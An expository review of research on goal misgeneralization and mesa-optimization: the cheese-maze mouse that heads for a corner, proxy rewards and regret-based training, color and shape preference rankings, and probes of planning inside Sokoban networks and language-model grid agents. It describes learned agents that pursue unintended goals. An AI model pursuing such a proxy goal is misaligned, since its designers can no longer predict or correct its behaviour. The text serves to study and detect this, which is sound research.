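The cheese channels are good evidence that the network represents a target internally, because changing them sends the mouse somewhere else. In this respect the network resembles the lawnmower that follows a stored bearing.

But the channels represent the cheese, which is the *intended* objective. The network is an example of goal misgeneralization because it steers the mouse toward the corner, and there is less evidence about how it represents that goal. Mini and colleagues built a "top-right vector" by comparing activity in a maze with activity in an altered copy where the mouse could get further up on the right. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the upper right, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They found no channels that track the corner as eleven channels track the cheese. The network may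 not need any, since the corner never moves. A fixed tendency toward the upper right, together with some processing of the walls, might be enough.

The channels are not evidence that the network searches, because search would require candidate routes with scores. Editing channel 55 moves the target rather than raising the score of a route the mouse had rejected, and Mini and colleagues did not look for such scores. A network that stores one target and follows a learned procedure for reaching it would respond to the edits in the same way.

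The effect of the number of steps to the cheese is the only result that hints at search. In one pair of mazes, the researchers kept the straight-line distances the same but made the walk to the cheese longer, and the mouse became far less likely to go for it. A network that compares route lengths would behave this way, but so would one in which a signal spreads from the cheese along the corridors, fading with each step, and the mouse responds to the strength that remains at the fork. It is unclear whether the 2019 definition would count this second process as search.

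### Writing the wrong goal down as a reward

Mini and colleagues worked out the mouse's tendencies after training, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose the unintended goal, or proxy, in advance. They wrote it as a second reward function, which they used only to score the finished policies. They built three small grid games modeled on those of Langosco and colleagues, and trained agents with different shares of *distinguishing* levels, in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behavior.

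| Game | Reward in training | Score for the proxy | Distinguishing levels needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for the cheese | 1 for the first visit to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for the cheese | 1 for reaching the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest | Average number of keys carried | About 10% |

With smaller shares, agents did well on the ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels, they earned little true reward but scored highly on the proxy, which shows that they could still navigate the mazes.

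In Keys and Chests, the proxy was hard to name. Even an agent that cares only about chests should make short detours to pick up several keys at once if this lets it open later chests sooner, so there is no sharp line between sensible and excessive key collecting. The researchers first describe a proxy that rewards both keys and chests, which is again a mixture, and then count the keys the agent carries. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys has probably collected too many.

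The thresholds also depend on design details. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels mostly prevented the failure, while two of these games required about five times that percentage. For Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish more noticeable by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When they gave it one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. An object's prominence in the input can thus affect what an agent ends up pursuing, even when the rewards are unchanged.

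Their remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and never reaches the cheese gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98. On a level with the cheese in the corner, the same mouse has almost no regret. A second program that picks training levels with high regret will therefore favor the rare levels that expose the wrong goal.

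In Cheese in the Corner, every version of this method prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels. The best version, which calculated the highest possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. That return is usually unknown in practice, so the more realistic versions use the best return the agent has achieved on the level. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimated regret is low even when a much higher return is possible. In Keys and Chests, one of these realistic versions did worse than ordinary training.

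The researchers also tested individual mice on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Many mice were neither cheese seekers nor corner seekers. They got the cheese in some positions and missed it in others, and some had isolated blind spots. An average return of one half could therefore come from a mouse that always finds the cheese in one half of the maze and never in the other. Mini and colleagues' description fits such a mouse better than either "cheese seeker" or "corner seeker" does.

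### Yellow things and line-shaped things

Position was one of the candidate goals in all the cheese mazes. Langosco and colleagues removed it in another experiment by training a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting runs in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. With about a hundred runs, the true rate could easily be 6 points higher or lower. In the 2021 version of the experiment, a mouse trained to reach a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

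Both mice followed color instead of shape. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, whether this is goal misgeneralization depends entirely on what the designers wanted. The first mouse has the wrong goal if they wanted lines, but the right one if they wanted yellow things. The coin game is ambiguous in the same way in principle, but most people assume its designers wanted the agent to get the coin.

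Brown and Young ran a much larger version of the experiment and found that shape usually mattered more than color, so the earlier result should not be taken to mean that such networks generally prefer color. They trained 12 agents in mazes of 8 by 8 squares, one for each combination of three colors (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The 96 agents with two stages of training, described earlier, began as copies of these 12. Brown and Young tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that the agent had never seen.

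The agents' choices formed a fairly consistent order. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent prefers one object to the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time. Training did not require such an order, because the agents learned to reach one object at a time.

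The feature an agent followed depended on the particular color and shape. An agent that had learned to reach a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things. An agent that had learned to reach a red diamond went for red things and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Brown and Young estimated how strongly each feature drives generalization. Their estimates were 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, the color of the walls. A thin diagonal line may drive generalization weakly, as a diamond does, which would explain Langosco and colleagues' result. But the two groups also used different networks and pictures, and nobody has tested the yellow line in Brown and Young's setup.

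Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. In their model, the value v of an object is the value of its color plus the value of its shape, and the agent chooses object A over object B, or reaches neither, with probability

P(A) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

When a red cross has a value of 2 and a blue cross has a value of 1, the agent reaches the red cross first in 67% of runs, the blue cross first in 24%, and neither in 9%. Simulated training raises the value of the rewarded object and of objects that the model treats as similar.

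The model has 57 parameters, fitted to the behavior of 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in some mazes. It predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases, or 79% excluding runs that reached neither object. A version based only on the last stage of training did noticeably worse.

A ranking of objects is a better response to the critics of single labels than a separate goal for each setting. An agent's behavior in 276 kinds of mazes fits a ranking of 24 objects, which mostly follows from the values of a few colors and shapes. An observer can state the ranking in advance and use it to predict the next choice. The claim is still only about behavior, because Brown and Young fitted the values to the agents' choices and did not look for them inside the networks. They also trained each agent only once, so chance may explain some of the differences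 between agents.

The ranking depends on an agent's earlier training as well as its final reward. One agent learned to reach a red cross from scratch. Another first learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. The second agent had a stronger preference for red after the second stage, but a far weaker preference for crosses than the first agent.

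## Looking for goals and plans inside trained networks

Brown and Young's ranking predicts which object an agent will go for, but it doesn't show whether anything in the network computes that ranking. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, and first they have to decide what to look for. The 2019 criterion requires a search scored by an explicit objective. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) use a weaker criterion in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. By their definition, a policy plans toward *internally represented goals* if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will bring about certain outcomes, which count as its goals.

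### A middle position

Both definitions depend on more than behavior and exclude the lookup table of maze moves and the mower that runs on two reflexes. They differ on four points.

The 2019 criterion requires an explicitly represented objective and a search through alternatives. Ngo and colleagues accept a learned reward model, but also an implicit representation, spread over weights and activations, that plays the same role. Under their definition, a policy could apparently qualify by predicting where one course of action leads and changing it when the predicted outcome is bad, without considering two candidates at once.

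The newer definition is stricter in another respect, because it requires prediction. DeepMind's flight assistant arguably meets the 2019 criterion because it gives every flight a score, but it doesn't predict the consequences of a booking. Each definition therefore covers some systems that the other excludes. The word "consistently" in the newer definition also rules out a network that plans only occasionally, and the 2019 criterion has no equivalent requirement.

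The clearest example is PlaNet, a 2018 agent with three learned parts, which estimate the current state, predict the next state from an action, and predict the reward in a state. At each step, PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts the states each would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards, and refines its choice. If the reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. Ngo and colleagues say it is unclear what the reward model had learned.

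PlaNet's parts are separate, so engineers can change one without changing the others, and can see which part is the planner and which is the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can recover this division from behavior alone.

The networks in the coin game and the mazes have no parts labeled this way. Ngo and colleagues leave open how much such policies plan toward internal goals, and base their argument on the expectation that more policies will do so.

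### A network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence on this question comes from agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level has four boxes and four targets. The agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.1 at every step.

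In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play this game. It behaved as if it planned, although nobody had built a planner into it. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these numbers three times before each move.

Two groups trained networks of this design and used probes to look inside them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reported their work in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) reported theirs in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. For each square, one probe predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen.

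Bush and colleagues gave each probe only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. Probes given the board itself did far worse, so the network, rather than the probe, had computed most of the answer. The probes' predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

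In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) showed that the probes were unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory and found that 59 directly hold parts of the plan. A high number at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

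### Rewriting the plan

Both groups then overwrote parts of the plan to see whether the agent would follow the altered version. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted an attempt as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves in standard levels, many of them difficult. In the figures below, their attempts count as successful if they could induce any alternative move.

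| What the researchers overwrote | Bush and colleagues, last layer | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024, probes | Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025, path channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own moves | 98.8% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| The moves of a box | 80.6% | 82.5% | 86.3% |

The box results agree well. The figures for the agent's own moves differ because the network uses that part of the plan only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In the hand-made levels, the agent was walking to the boxes. As a baseline for the 98.8% figure, random patterns of about the same size sent the agent along the long route in 28% of attempts, with wide variation between patterns. For boxes, random patterns worked only 4% of the time.

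When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and went back to it. The network therefore keeps correcting its plan rather than just carrying out whatever is written in its memory.

### Time to think

Extra computation improves the plan. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the decoded plan came steadily closer to what the agent later did. In the 2024 experiments, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels the agent solved only with these extra steps, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early and often blocked the other boxes.

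The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives the network more time to plan, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improves about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments, and that forcing the network to take six thinking steps removes about three quarters of the early circles. When they retrained the network with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of the circles with waiting.

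Evidence from inside the network supports the view that the agent walks in circles to delay an irreversible push until its plan is ready. An observer who saw only the agent's path would have to attribute the circles to clumsiness or a preference for circling. Behavioral measures that treat every detour as random error would count the circling as evidence that the agent lacks the goal.

### Is this search by an explicit objective?

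Taufeeque and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds a route:

- The first arrows appear next to the boxes and the targets.
- Each update extends them by about one square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with a preference for straight lines.
- Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that an alternative can grow.
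- Where arrows on one square conflict, they suppress each other until the strongest is left.

They tested several of these steps. When they changed the numbers at a wall from negative to positive, the plan went through the wall. When they cut the connections that make "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. They also found the same structure in four more networks trained from different random starts.

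They conclude from this that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. The 2024 paper had reported the opposite, with low confidence, because it had not found the network holding several plans at once or attaching a value to each. The later work shows that the network holds rival routes at once and has a mechanism that picks between them, so the network meets the part of the 2019 criterion about comparing alternatives.

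The part of the criterion about the objective is harder to judge. The closest thing to a score is the strength of the arrows. Targets raise it and walls lower it, but it doesn't include a penalty for each step. In one test, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short instead, the network took the shorter one. The network normally takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it scores them higher.

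The arrows also make up the plan. The same number marks a push to the right and shows how well that route is doing, so an experimenter can't raise a rejected plan's score without changing something else. Giving the longer route a head start is about as close to that as an experiment can get. If "explicitly represented" only requires numbers that track a route's prospects and determine which route is chosen, the network is a mesa-optimizer. If it requires an objective that could be replaced without changing the search, as with PlaNet's reward model, nobody has shown that this network has one.

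Ngo and colleagues' definition fits better, because the network has learned part of a model of what moves do and selects routes by whether they get boxes to targets. The network also uses the kind of spreading signal that was only one possible explanation of the mouse's choices in the cheese maze.

### The question the Sokoban studies didn't ask

None of these studies tested for an unintended goal. The agent learned to put boxes on targets, as its designers wanted, and no new setting made a proxy for that goal lead to different behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's internal values leave out the step cost, but they call this difference from the reward benign. In both of their papers, they hope that identifying a model's goal directly will help detect and correct goal misgeneralization.

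The network would be well suited to such a test. Researchers could train it with every target in the right half of the board, then put the targets on the left. Backward routes normally start at the targets. If they started where the targets had been during training instead, researchers could see the wrong goal in the plan before the agent moved.

The studies include a capability failure that can be explained by the network's internals. The network was trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it can play on larger ones with a substitute output layer. It solves zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 and fails on larger ones. On large boards, the arrows fade as a route gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. This change strengthened the planning without altering the representation of the targets, which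 is good evidence that the agent was still pursuing the targets and failed because its plan didn't extend far enough.

### Mistakes that make sense on a wrong map

Finding goals and plans is much harder in language models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes the existing mechanistic work on agents as limited to toy environments or static settings. The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues also use a toy environment, but they address whether a model that makes a bad move has stopped pursuing its goal or is wrong about where things are, which can't be determined from its behavior.

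Suppose the goal square is straight above the agent, but the model's internal map places it two columns further left. A step to the left makes the real route longer, but it is one of the best moves on the model's map. Judging the model only by the real grid therefore makes it look less goal-directed than it is.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to recover the map from the model's internal activity. Given that activity and a square's coordinates, the probe predicts what is there. It identified about 70% of squares correctly. It nearly always marked the goal's true square as a goal, but it often also marked neighboring squares, and it recovered walls poorly. At each step, they calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's move. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map.

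This figure shows how an apparent failure can be goal-directed given a false belief, but it doesn't establish that most of these failures were. A move that is wrong for the true goal would often be right if the goal were on another square, so some mistakes would look optimal even on a map decoded from an unrelated grid. The model's moves also fit the real grid better overall, where about 87% were optimal, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map.

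Arghal and colleagues attribute this to their method, which reduces a blurred map to one most likely position for the goal and one for the agent. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did. This correction is reasonable, but allowing more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

Probes also decoded the model's plans. They predicted its next step correctly 41.5% of the time before it had reasoned about its move and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. For longer plans, accuracy fell after reasoning. Before reasoning, the first five steps were all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, perhaps because the model's internal representations had by then shifted toward the next action.

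Changing a network's internal activity to alter its moves worked in Sokoban but mostly failed here. The researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing it in a single layer, at the kind of positions where probes had decoded the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's description is close to showing it another grid, so the changed moves don't show that the decoded map guides the model's choices.

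### Decodable but not used

The same problem arises in Sokoban for the information that comes closest to a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. The probe did moderately well, but overwriting the information it had found changed the agent's actions as intended in only 4.6% of cases. The probe may have picked up a by-product of the plan. The test is inconclusive, though, because the researchers edited the information about one square and left contradictory information about the rest of the board in place. The later analysis found that even the successful probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

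Rajcic and Søgaard raise the more basic objection that a probe needs labeled examples, so whoever trains it must already have a list of goals. A probe trained to distinguish "cheese" from "corner" cannot identify "yellow things" as the goal. Looking inside a network therefore doesn't avoid the problem that behavioral methods have with their lists of candidate goals. The problem applies less to path channels, because the researchers found them by inspection, but they already knew that plans in Sokoban consist of pushes.

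The second part of the objection is that networks can implement the same goal in many ways, even within a single network. To illustrate this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly.

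The experiment supports a narrower claim, because sorting data points is a goal only in the thin sense that the wolf detector has one, and because raw weights are a difficult place to look. A network's units can often be reordered without changing what it computes. The five Sokoban networks stored their plans in different channels, and an automatic procedure still found similar structure in all of them. But it had to label the channels separately for each network, so the objection counts against a universal goal detector.

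Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that a goal has to be inside the system. In their example, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its goal depends partly on its surroundings, where the yellow things are cheese. For goal misgeneralization, the useful part is the internal search for something yellow, because it predicts what the mouse will do when something else is yellow. Their evidence from neuroscience is harder to dismiss. In one study of mice, brain cells tracked progress through a task whose structure stayed the same while its goals varied. An animal or a network might reach its destination by tracking progress like this, without representing the destination.

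### What a goal representation has to do

If finding a representation isn't enough, researchers need to know what would make it represent a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) name two properties: a goal controls behavior rationally, by favoring actions likely to achieve it, and it combines with other goals and with knowledge of the world. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

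Combining goals differs from blending behaviors. In their example, a rat has learned one detour to collect a blue cheese on the way to a large one, and another to collect a pink cheese. Averaging the two paths could take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. A rat that combined the goals would collect all three. A similar test could help distinguish a network with several goals from one with several habits.

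Abel and Ho also separate the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. The goals "eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but call for nearly the same behavior. This distinction matters for the Sokoban network because its arrows contain no preference for short routes, yet the speed at which they spread makes the network take short routes in ordinary levels. A researcher who inferred the goal from the arrows alone would miss the whole system's preference for short routes.

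The test for the second property comes from research on animal learning, and Abel and Ho credit it to Anthony Dickinson. In a *reward devaluation* experiment, an outcome stops being rewarding, for instance because the experimenter moves the water in a rat's maze. The rat's earlier trips to the old place served a goal if it soon stops going there, and were a habit if it keeps going.

The cheese maze resembles this experiment. The mouse, trained with cheese only in the corner, kept running there after researchers moved the cheese. By the devaluation test, that looks like a habit. Langosco and colleagues described it as the pursuit of another goal, reaching the corner, and moving the cheese did not make that goal less valuable. The test can't be used to choose between these descriptions, because the experimenter would have to know already which outcome the animal was pursuing.

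A frozen policy of this kind also cannot learn that an outcome has lost its value, but researchers can test whether its behavior adapts to new facts about the world. The mouse's behavior adapts enough for it to reach the corner of a new maze, and the Sokoban network adapts even better. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear and disappear in the middle of a level, the decoded plan changed to fit the new layout.

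Language models are easier to test, because a prompt can change how useful an object is. Arghal and colleagues told their model what keys and doors do, then gave it grids with no door and two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key. They suspect the model learned to associate keys with progress from text about games. That would make the attraction closer to a habit than to a goal, since the model had enough information to work out that the key was useless and often picked it up anyway.
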